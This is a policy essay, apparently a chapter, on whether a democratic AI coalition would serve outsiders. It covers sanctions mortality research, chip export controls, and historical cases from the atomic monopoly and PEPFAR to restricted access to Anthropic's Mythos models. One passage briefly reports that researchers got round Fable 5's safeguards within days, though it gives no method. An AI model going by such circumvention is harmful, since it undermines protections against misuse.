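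### Benefits with conditions

Amodei compared his 2024 offer of benefits in return for support to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Through it, the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, which started up in 1967 and later made medical isotopes. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. When the fuel ran low three decades later, Iran cited its patients as the reason for enriching uranium to 20 per cent. Because the patients' treatment had depended on good relations between the two governments, Iran's government could use them as an excuse once those relations turned hostile.

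Forethought proposes denying AI products to countries not in good standing and calls this an "enforcement mechanism". The loss is meant to make governments obey, so a patient losing her medicine is part of how the penalty works.

A bloc might withhold something from a country either to disarm its police or to put pressure on its government. These motives usually lead to the same policy, but not for a cancer drug. The police have no use for the drug, so a bloc that only wanted to disarm them would sell it. A bloc that wanted to pressure the government would have a strong reason to withhold it, because few losses are more painful.

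Is it fair for people to suffer for the choices of a government they did not elect? Voters in a democracy share some responsibility for what their government does, although children and people who voted for the losing side share much less. The woman in Chengdu has never had a vote that could change her government. Supporters of sanctions usually reply that harm to civilians is a side effect and that the target government could end it by giving way. In 1999, the philosopher Joy Gordon compared sanctions to siege warfare, which raises a problem for this reply. In a siege, civilians go hungry long before soldiers do, and the besieger still bears some responsibility for that even though the ruler could surrender.

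Consent from the people harmed would be a better answer. The African National Congress asked foreign countries for sanctions against apartheid, knowing that black workers would lose jobs. Nobody can hold an honest poll in Sichuan to learn whether people there would accept similar losses. Uyghur groups in exile have asked for action against surveillance companies. Their request supports disarming the police, but not withholding medicines from patients to pressure the government. The bloc can justify the harm from disarmament to the people who suffer it, as long as it keeps that harm as small as it can.

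### What sanctions have done to civilians

Economic sanctions are the closest thing to denial that researchers have studied at length. For *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Countries under sanctions are often poor or at war anyway, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also checked whether deaths began to rise before sanctions or only afterwards. Finally, they used votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment, because the United States and Europe are less likely to impose sanctions on countries that vote as they do, and those votes shouldn't otherwise affect death rates.

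Sanctions raised deaths among children under five by about 9 per cent and among people aged 60 to 80 by about 2 per cent. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality more the longer they lasted, by about 6 per cent in the first three years, 9 per cent in the next three and more than 10 per cent after that. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral American and European sanctions caused 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a range from 368,000 to 761,000. Some estimates of all deaths from war are about as high.

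The percentages are more believable than the total. The study puts the total at 564,000 deaths a year, or 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. That implies nearly 16 million deaths a year in those countries, more than a quarter of the world's. The sanctioned countries therefore probably include China, which has been under American and European arms embargoes since 1989. If so, the total applies an average effect, estimated partly from countries with crippled economies, to a country with a booming economy that was only barred from buying Western weapons.

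They found no significant effect from UN sanctions, but they warn that this doesn't prove such sanctions harmless. An earlier review, *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, reports that UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years. Weisbrot and Rodríguez also have interests of their own. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that Weisbrot helps to run, funded their study, and Rodríguez is an expert witness in lawsuits about Venezuela. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) nevertheless called the study's evidence compelling in *Beyond national resilience*, published in the same journal.

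Work on Venezuela by two of the three authors has drawn fiercer criticism. In 2019 Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs blamed American financial sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths there in 2017 and 2018. *Revisiting the evidence*, a Brookings paper, replied that their method could not show what the sanctions had caused. Rodríguez (2026) points out that the economy shrank by 6.7 per cent a year in the four years before sanctions and by 23.5 per cent a year in the first four years under them. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles answer that it still did better than a straight-line extension of the earlier trend would predict. Both sides accept that Venezuela was already in a deep recession before the sanctions. They disagree about what would have happened without them, which data on what did happen cannot fully settle.

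Even narrow measures can harm people they aren't aimed at. When the United States tried to cut armed groups in Congo off from their mines, infant mortality rose because families lost mining income, according to a study covered in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*. Think Global Health describes research on 88 aid cutoffs by donors between 1990 and 2019, which found that mortality rose by 3.1 per cent among infants and 6.4 per cent among mothers.

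### Iraq and the humanitarian exemption

The Security Council's embargo on Iraq, which began in August 1990, exempted medicine from the first day. But Iraq could no longer sell its oil, so it had little money to buy any. In 1999 UNICEF estimated that half a million fewer young children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That figure did more than any other to discredit broad sanctions, and it was probably wrong. Surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall found no such surge in deaths, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that his government had rigged the data. Governments under sanctions have good reason to exaggerate the harm, and those imposing them have good reason to play it down, so a coalition that wanted to know how chip controls affected Chinese patients could not rely on Beijing's figures or its own.

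From 1996 to 2003 the Oil-for-Food programme let Iraq sell about $64 billion of oil under UN supervision and spend most of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saddam Hussein's government chose who bought the oil and, in most of the country, who supplied the goods. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker found that the government had collected about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and illegal surcharges. This was less than 3 per cent of the sales, and smuggling outside the programme earned the government several times as much. The UN could easily have reduced the illegal payments by choosing the suppliers itself.

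In December 2022 the Security Council replaced much of its case-by-case permission with a standing rule. Under resolution 2664, UN agencies, the Red Cross and many charities may pay for and deliver what is needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs without breaking a UN asset freeze, even if some of the money reaches a sanctioned person. They must make reasonable efforts to limit any such benefit to sanctioned people. Fourteen members voted in favour and India abstained. The Council openly accepted that a little diversion is justified in order to reach civilians, a trade-off no government has yet accepted for AI.

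The UN's humanitarian exemption covers only the UN's own asset freezes. It doesn't apply to sanctions the US imposes itself, although the US Treasury issued similar exemptions for many of those within weeks of the UN's. It also doesn't apply to export controls on chips. An equivalent for AI would have to name both the organisations that may deliver medical services and the computing power they may use, so that a cloud company could serve a hospital without first seeking legal advice.

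### How far the comparison holds

It would be wrong to apply the mortality figures for sanctions to chip controls, because sanctions take away income and goods that people already have, while chip controls mostly withhold something new. A hospital in Chengdu that never gets the best AI can still do everything it did last year, and China can still buy food and make most of its own medicines.

But withholding a new technology can still kill people. Doctors first treated a patient with insulin in 1922. A country without it for the next ten years would have been no worse off than in 1921, but its diabetics would have kept dying of a disease that others could treat. The distinction between harming them and failing to help them matters to philosophers, and it should matter to a bloc that puts its own citizens first, but it matters much less to one that claims to serve everyone, especially if supplying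 the drug would cost it almost nothing.

Once hospitals have reorganised their work around an AI system, taking it away is much more like cutting off aid than withholding a new good. Some Chinese companies already depend on rented chips in this way, and the 90-day deadline will show how many can replace them.

The bloc's restrictions also reach beyond its own products. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company may need an American licence to rent its own machines to a Chinese customer. Senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The bloc needs a better reason to stop others from supplying Chinese customers than to refuse to supply them itself.

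### An AI doctor for Chengdu

Suppose a company in a member state builds an AI doctor that reads scans, checks prescriptions and helps to find new treatments. Its benefits could reach a woman in Chengdu in four obvious ways, each of which gives her government different opportunities.

| Route | What officials could divert | What they could censor | What they could monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, with the model on foreign servers | Answers, which they could use to train a copy | The whole service, by blocking it | Whatever she types on a hospital's network |
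| Finished drugs and vaccines | The drugs, by selling them or favouring loyalists | A drug, by refusing to approve it | Prescriptions, as they can now |
| A neutral organisation that runs the service | Machines, if it keeps any in China | The service, by expelling the organisation | Records, by putting pressure on local staff |
| Open-weight release | The model itself | Its answers, by retraining it | Records on the hospital's own computers |

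Hosted access keeps the model out of police hands, and the company could restrict the model to medical questions. If someone posed as a doctor and trained a copy on its answers, the copy would mostly be good at medicine. Privacy is a harder problem. A patient should not use a hospital computer to ask about injuries from a police beating. Foreign intelligence agencies might also want the records of several million Chinese patients, so the company would need to keep as few as possible. The company's government could also cut off access on a whim. Even allies lost access to American models for a time in June 2026.

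Finished drugs are much safer to send. The AI stays in Lyon or Boston and only pills cross the border, so the police gain nothing they could use for surveillance. The main obstacle might be the Chinese government. During the pandemic it never approved BioNTech's covid vaccine for Chinese citizens on the mainland, although it let Germans living there have it in late 2022. A coalition cannot force a government to accept a medicine, but it can still offer it. I don't expect many of the coalition's security officials to object, since pills, unlike chips, can't be used to run AI.

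A neutral organisation, such as a Swiss foundation or a branch of the World Health Organization, could make hosted access more reliable. It could hold a contract that the company's government had agreed not to interrupt, and keep patients' records away from both sides. Iraq's experience suggests that the organisation should choose its own suppliers. Its local staff would still have to obey Chinese law, so Anthropic's objection to Chinese-owned companies would apply to them too.

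Only an open-weight model would pass the guarantee test, because the hospital could keep it whatever happened between the governments. The police could also keep it and remove its safeguards. That hardly matters for a model that only reads scans, but a general model that can make a difficult diagnosis can probably also read intercepted messages. It might also help someone design a dangerous virus, which would threaten patients everywhere. The bloc could reasonably publish narrow medical models and keep the general ones on its own servers.

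Much of the benefit of AI is already available in China and beyond. A hospital in Chengdu can run Kimi, which is close to the frontier, and so can the police. Releasing a medical model no better than Kimi would therefore do little for either. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese companies sell cheap, effective AI across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there, but a hospital manager in Nairobi might mainly see a scan-reader she could afford. Chinese companies cannot yet supply the newest AI-designed drugs, or enough chips to run good models for everyone who needs them.

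### Protection from the police

Supporters of denial answer that Chengdu has dissidents as well as patients, and that a dissident is safer if the police have worse AI, especially if better AI could make repression permanent. Some evidence supports them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of controlled American chips on China's AI "huge, really huge". It also reports that the Chinese army buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, so a weaker commercial industry means weaker tools for the state.

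The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) disputes this. It argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian, and that the designers of the controls almost never acknowledge what AI could do for Chinese healthcare. It also argues that no government would let its security services process sensitive data on foreign clouds. That seems right, so the remote-access rule will rarely deprive the police of computing power directly. But it may still affect them later, because a company can train a model in Malaysia, bring it back to China and sell it to the police.

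The protection a chip shortage gives people depends on what the police want to use the chips for. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose each of its 1.4 billion people writes 3,000 tokens a day, and one chip can process 10,000 tokens a second. About 5,000 chips, or 0.25 per cent of the total, could then process everything people in China write. No export control could make chips scarce enough to prevent that, because the police would get them long before hospitals did.

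An AI agent that watched one person all day and analysed what it saw would need far more computing power. If one chip could run 100 such agents, watching the whole population would take 14 million chips, seven times what China had. The controls might therefore protect most Chinese people from this kind of surveillance for years, but they would do much less for the roughly 12 million Uyghurs. Watching all of them would take 120,000 chips, 6 per cent of China's total, and the government has already shown it will spend heavily on Xinjiang. These figures are rough guesses, and better software will lower them.

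A medical exemption should probably give Chinese hospitals remote access to chips rather than the chips themselves. If the coalition sold the hospitals 120,000 chips and the police seized them, the police would have enough to watch every Uyghur. The coalition could instead let the hospitals use the same number of chips in Singapore, for medical work only, where the Chinese police couldn't seize them.

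## How democracies have used such advantages toward outsiders

Letting hospitals in Chengdu use chips in Singapore would help only if the coalition kept allowing it, even though the patients cannot vote in any member state. Elected governments have held comparable advantages before. The United States once had the only atomic bombs, rich democracies had first access to covid vaccines, and American taxpayers paid for HIV treatment across much of Africa. In 2026, an American company and the American government decided who could use an AI model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software.

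### Why leaders might ignore people who cannot vote for them

The usual theoretical reason to doubt that democracies will serve outsiders comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists. They call everyone with a formal part in choosing a leader the *selectorate*, and the members whose support keeps the leader in office the *winning coalition*. Leaders want to stay in power, so they spend money on whatever pleases the winning coalition most.

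Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend. If 1,000 generals and officials keep him in power, he can give each of them $1 million, which matters more to them than clean water. If he needs 50 million voters, the same money comes to $20 each. A water system worth $100 to each voter would win him more support, so he builds it, and even people who voted against him can drink the water. On this theory, democracies have better public services because their leaders need too many supporters to buy them all off with cash.

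The woman in Chengdu has no say in who becomes the American president, so a president gains nothing directly from helping her. A president who spent heavily on foreigners might lose to a rival who promised to spend the money at home.

Foreign aid often fits this bleak picture. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that a country's American aid rises by 59 per cent when it takes one of the Council's rotating seats. The seat makes the country's vote more useful to the United States but doesn't increase its people's need for aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that autocrats sell such favours for little aid because they have to share it with only a few supporters.

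The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's statistical tests handled democracy wrongly, and that most of the results disappeared when they corrected the error. The book's authors replied with new tests that largely supported the original results.

The theory also gives more reason for hope than it seems to. A large winning coalition spreads the cost of helping foreigners over many people, so a leader can gain support by helping them even if voters care only slightly about strangers. A $1 billion drug programme for foreigners would cost each of the 50 million voters $20, and a president could gain votes with it if the average voter would happily give $25. The dictator's 1,000 supporters would have to give up $1 million each. Churches, exiles and campaigners can also give politicians a reason to care about foreigners they would otherwise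 ignore.

So a democracy will probably treat outsiders fairly well when each voter has to give up little, but much worse when voters are afraid or want something scarce that outsiders also want.

### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. In 1945 it dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. Most of the dead were civilians who, like people in Chengdu today, lived under a rival government they had no way to remove.

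In October 1945, President Truman told a crowd in New York that America regarded its possession of the atomic bomb as a "sacred trust". He did not attack the Soviet Union, although some people wanted him to threaten or even attack it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he supplied the city by air instead of fighting his way in.

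It is hard to judge how much credit Truman deserves for not attacking the Soviet Union, because an attack would probably have failed. The United States had only about 9 bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe. Truman may have been restrained by conscience, weakness or both, whereas a bloc with a decisive strategic advantage in AI could be restrained only by conscience.

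Truman also offered to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 his envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

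Historians disagree about who was to blame for the Baruch Plan's failure. Stalin already had spies in the American project and his own urgent programme, so he might have refused any terms. But Baruch asked him to open his country to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs until they were satisfied, and Washington would probably have refused the same terms from Moscow. Forethought's plan has the same difficulty, since China would have to stop training frontier models first and then trust the coalition's founders to keep their promises.

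Some allies and bystanders fared badly too. British scientists had helped build the bomb under wartime agreements, but in 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets with any country, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. That March the US Navy moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test bombs there. An American officer told them it was "for the good of mankind". The United States became their trustee under the United Nations the next year, while they were going hungry on the island where the Navy had put them. Nobody has managed to resettle Bikini permanently.

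### Vaccines for voters first

By mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a covid vaccine, governments had reserved nearly 7.5 billion doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that 51 per cent of these would go to rich countries with 14 per cent of the world's people. These advance purchases helped everyone else by paying companies to build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. But they also made poor countries wait behind rich ones for doses.

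COVAX, a scheme run by the World Health Organization and its partners, was supposed to prevent this and aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain had begun vaccinating. By December it had delivered a little over 900 million doses, and fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received even one. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date, it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses.

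Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022) that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 million and 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021. Gavi, which helped run the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, credits it with saving 2.7 million lives in poorer countries.

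India, a poorer democracy, also put its voters first. COVAX had relied on a vaccine manufacturer there, but when infections surged in the spring of 2021, the Indian government halted most exports for months. Its leaders would have found it very hard to explain to grieving families why doses were leaving the country. China, which had few infections at the time, exported more than a billion doses that year, though it sold most of them.

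In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on covid products so that more countries could make them. Richer members resisted, and the members took 20 months to agree on a much narrower version. Poor countries could speak and vote, but the doses had mostly gone elsewhere by the time the members acted on the request.

In January 2023, after Beijing had dropped its covid restrictions and infections were spreading quickly, the European Union offered China free vaccines. The Chinese government replied that it had enough. The EU had doses to spare by then, so its voters gave up almost nothing, but the offer is still evidence that democracies will help people under a government they distrust.

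### Twenty-five million lives, and a pause

The best example of generosity is PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV and AIDS that President George W. Bush started in 2003. The American government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. In a more independent study in 2012, Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared the programme's main African countries with others nearby and concluded that it had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths between 2004 and 2008.

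None of the patients could vote in America, and many lived under autocrats. Vietnam, a communist state that had defeated the United States in a war, was one of the programme's 15 priority countries, and it did not have to hold elections before its clinics received help. The programme has cost each American less than $20 a year, and evangelical Christians and AIDS activists, who agreed on little else, both supported it. It therefore fits the hopeful version of selectorate theory well.

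On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump paused almost all foreign aid. Officials soon exempted life-saving treatment, but some clinics had already closed or lost their staff. By July the administration had cancelled more than 80 per cent of programmes at USAID, the main aid agency, and shut the agency.

Estimates of the harm are projections that depend heavily on what happens next. UNAIDS calculated that about 4 million more people would die of AIDS by 2029 if American money for HIV stopped for good and nobody replaced it. Some of the money continued, partly because Congress refused to cancel some of PEPFAR's funds. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* (2025) that the wider cuts could cause 14 million extra deaths by 2030. By their method, USAID saved nearly 92 million lives over 21 years, a figure that may include some lives saved by other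 causes. Even if the cuts cause only a fraction of the deaths projected, they would still be among the deadliest budget decisions in history.

Groups that ran the programmes sued and won payment for some of the work they had already done. A patient in Kampala had relied on the pills for 15 years but had no contract to sue over. Her experience is a better guide than theory to what the woman in Chengdu could expect if her supply of medicine depended on good will.

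### Who could use Mythos

The AI case began in early April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic did not offer it to the public because a tool that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to widen the programme further and predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The European Union negotiated access to the next version, Mythos 5, for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.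 Anthropic then released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, to everyone it serves.

Within days, researchers showed how to get round those safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the US Department of Commerce then ordered the company to cut off every user who was not an American national, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for all users.

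Approved American government bodies and Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with better safeguards. More than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the order, but the new safeguards may have mattered more than the letter. Anthropic also found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration attack, which suggests that the order did little to keep the technique from anyone.

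The order hardly affected the woman in Chengdu, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. It instead affected people in allied and non-aligned countries. When American officials became alarmed, they allowed access only to American nationals, which excluded even a British engineer in California, though supporters of a democratic coalition imagine that it would include allies such as Britain and Japan.

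Europeans responded by asking for more access and planning to reduce their need for it. On 1 July a spokesman for the European Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, so the deal reached in early June had evidently not settled the matter. He added that European law was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Neither the Commission nor the Emirates got a guarantee of access, since the Commerce Department can withdraw it again whenever it thinks fit.

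That same June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI met the leaders of the G7 democracies in France and asked them to form an international AI coalition led by the United States. The proposal covered access to advanced models, so it would presumably have given allies some of the say Sharaf wanted.

### Who was left out, and whether the repairs reached them

Anthropic did not name the countries where its new partners are based. Even if the partners came from 25 different countries, 168 of the UN's 193 members would have none. Those 168 almost certainly include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and probably most African countries.

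But a repair can reach many more people than the model that found the flaw. Many of the new partners maintain software that organisations around the world use, and Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a partner fixes a program that a hospital in Chengdu runs, the hospital can make itself safer by installing the update, without a licence and without Beijing joining any coalition.

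This protection is incomplete. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing them as the bottleneck, so many were presumably still open. An update also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a clinic in Nairobi that updates its computers once a year could be in more danger for several months than if nobody had found it. Partners search their own software, so no partner would check a records system written for hospitals in Sichuan. American agencies, some of which have had access to Mythos, may keep the flaws they discover secret for spying if an official review approves.

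On balance, outsiders were probably safer than if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once or kept it to itself. How much safer is unknown, because the number of flaws found doesn't show how many repairs reached computers in Chengdu or Nairobi. Outsiders benefited because they happened to use the same software as the insiders, so they would benefit much less if China and the West came to use entirely different systems.

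### A bloc chosen for its minerals

Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, is the closest thing to an actual bloc. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). About 10 more had signed only a looser AI Opportunity Statement, which had 35 signatories.

Pax Silica is not a coalition of democracies. Its members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, and Kazakhstan, where no election has ever removed a president. Canada, Estonia and Taiwan are democracies but only observers. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which members sign, never mentions democracy or human rights. It promises prosperity to "our peoples" and access to advanced technology for "trusted partners", and nothing for anyone else. Amodei would require applicants to give up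 AI-powered repression, but Pax Silica has no such condition.

What members can supply matters more. Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and provided 28 per cent of what American reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Selectorate theory would predict a partner like this, because American voters gain from cheap uranium, while the political rights of Kazakhs do not affect American electricity bills.

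Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has called it a "two-way street" between the United States and its members. In remarks the Hudson Institute published, he also said that American-led systems must become "the global default" and complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Europeans who lost access to Fable 5 in June might have said the same about their dependence on the United States.

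### The demand to choose

Kazakhstan also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's rival body. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both sides. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

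There is no public sign that the State Department sent the draft, which had no date. A week after the report, the department had still not publicly adopted the draft's position. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as "signaling" that dual membership might not be possible. A few days later, though, the American consul general in Almaty said relations had never been stronger (Kemelova 2026, *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*). Trump has invited Kazakhstan's president to the G20 summit in Miami this month.

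On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did most other members, so its absence proves little. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five planned working groups, but the publication could not establish how much of a promised $250 million fund the government had spent. The signatories have not agreed on common export controls, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

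China's foreign ministry responded that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed circles around it. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle". But according to AsiaOne, Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models.

If Washington enforced the choice, the pressure would be heaviest on countries like Kenya and Brazil, which can now bargain with both sides. A hospital in Nairobi might have to give up Chinese models to keep American ones, or the reverse. The letter is still a draft, so it is evidence of what some American officials want, not of what the bloc has done.

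### The record on welfare, guarantees and voice

| Case | Welfare | Guarantee | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | No attack on the Soviet Union, but terrible harm to people in Japan and on Bikini | None. The Baruch Plan never took effect | Moscow could reject the plan. The Bikinians had no real say |
| Covid vaccines | Millions of lives saved, many of them months late | Too weak to protect COVAX's place in the queue | A hearing at the World Trade Organization, with a late and narrow result |
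| PEPFAR | About 25 million lives saved, by the American government's count | None. The president paused it in a day | Very little over whether it continued |
| Mythos and Fable | Probably safer software, by an unknown amount | None, even for allies | Complaints after the event |
| Pax Silica | No direct benefit so far for non-members | None | Members only |

Democracies have done more for outsiders' welfare than a cynic would expect. They did the most good where it cost each voter little, as with HIV drugs and surplus vaccines, and the least where their own citizens wanted the same doses. This is roughly what selectorate theory implies if voters care a little about strangers. But their record on guaranteeing these benefits is bad in every case. The lack of guarantees matters even to someone who cares only about welfare, because the people who lost their HIV treatment in 2025 had done nothing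 to forfeit it.

An autocracy with the same advantages might have done worse. Few people in Warsaw or West Berlin in 1946 would have preferred that Stalin, rather than the United States, had the only atomic bombs. China's vaccine exports show that an autocracy can also help outsiders, though China has never run anything like PEPFAR, the American program that funds HIV treatment abroad.

### How much a few cases can predict

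The first Intelsat also belongs in the count, since the United States promised to renegotiate its control of the satellite network and did so. That makes one firm guarantee in six cases. If democracies gave outsiders such guarantees half the time, the chance of seeing at most one in six cases would be 11 per cent; if they did so a quarter of the time, it would be 53 per cent. The record is decent evidence that binding guarantees are not the norm, but it can't show that they are impossible or even very rare.

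Even that calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the cases as independent when the United States played a leading part in all of them. The cases are also famous ones, not a random sample, and choosing the Marshall Plan and the Iraq war instead would give a different picture. The American government has changed too. The aid cuts and the June order both came from an administration under which the country lost its rating as a liberal democracy, so Truman's restraint or Bush's generosity may be a poor guide to what the government would do in 2028.

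These cases resemble different parts of what an AI coalition would hold. A drug designed by AI is like HIV treatment, since it is cheap to copy and has no military use. The record suggests that a coalition might well sell it to Chengdu, but might also stop without warning. Advanced chips are like vaccines in early 2021, because a voter's employer could have used any chip that goes to a foreign hospital, so outsiders should expect to wait for them. Frontier models that can attack computer systems are closer to the atomic bomb. The American government cut off its allies from both when it became afraid.

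A decisive strategic advantage differs from all of these cases. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years, but even then it could not have defeated the Soviet Union easily. No democracy has yet held power that nobody could resist, so we don't know whether one would show restraint in that position.
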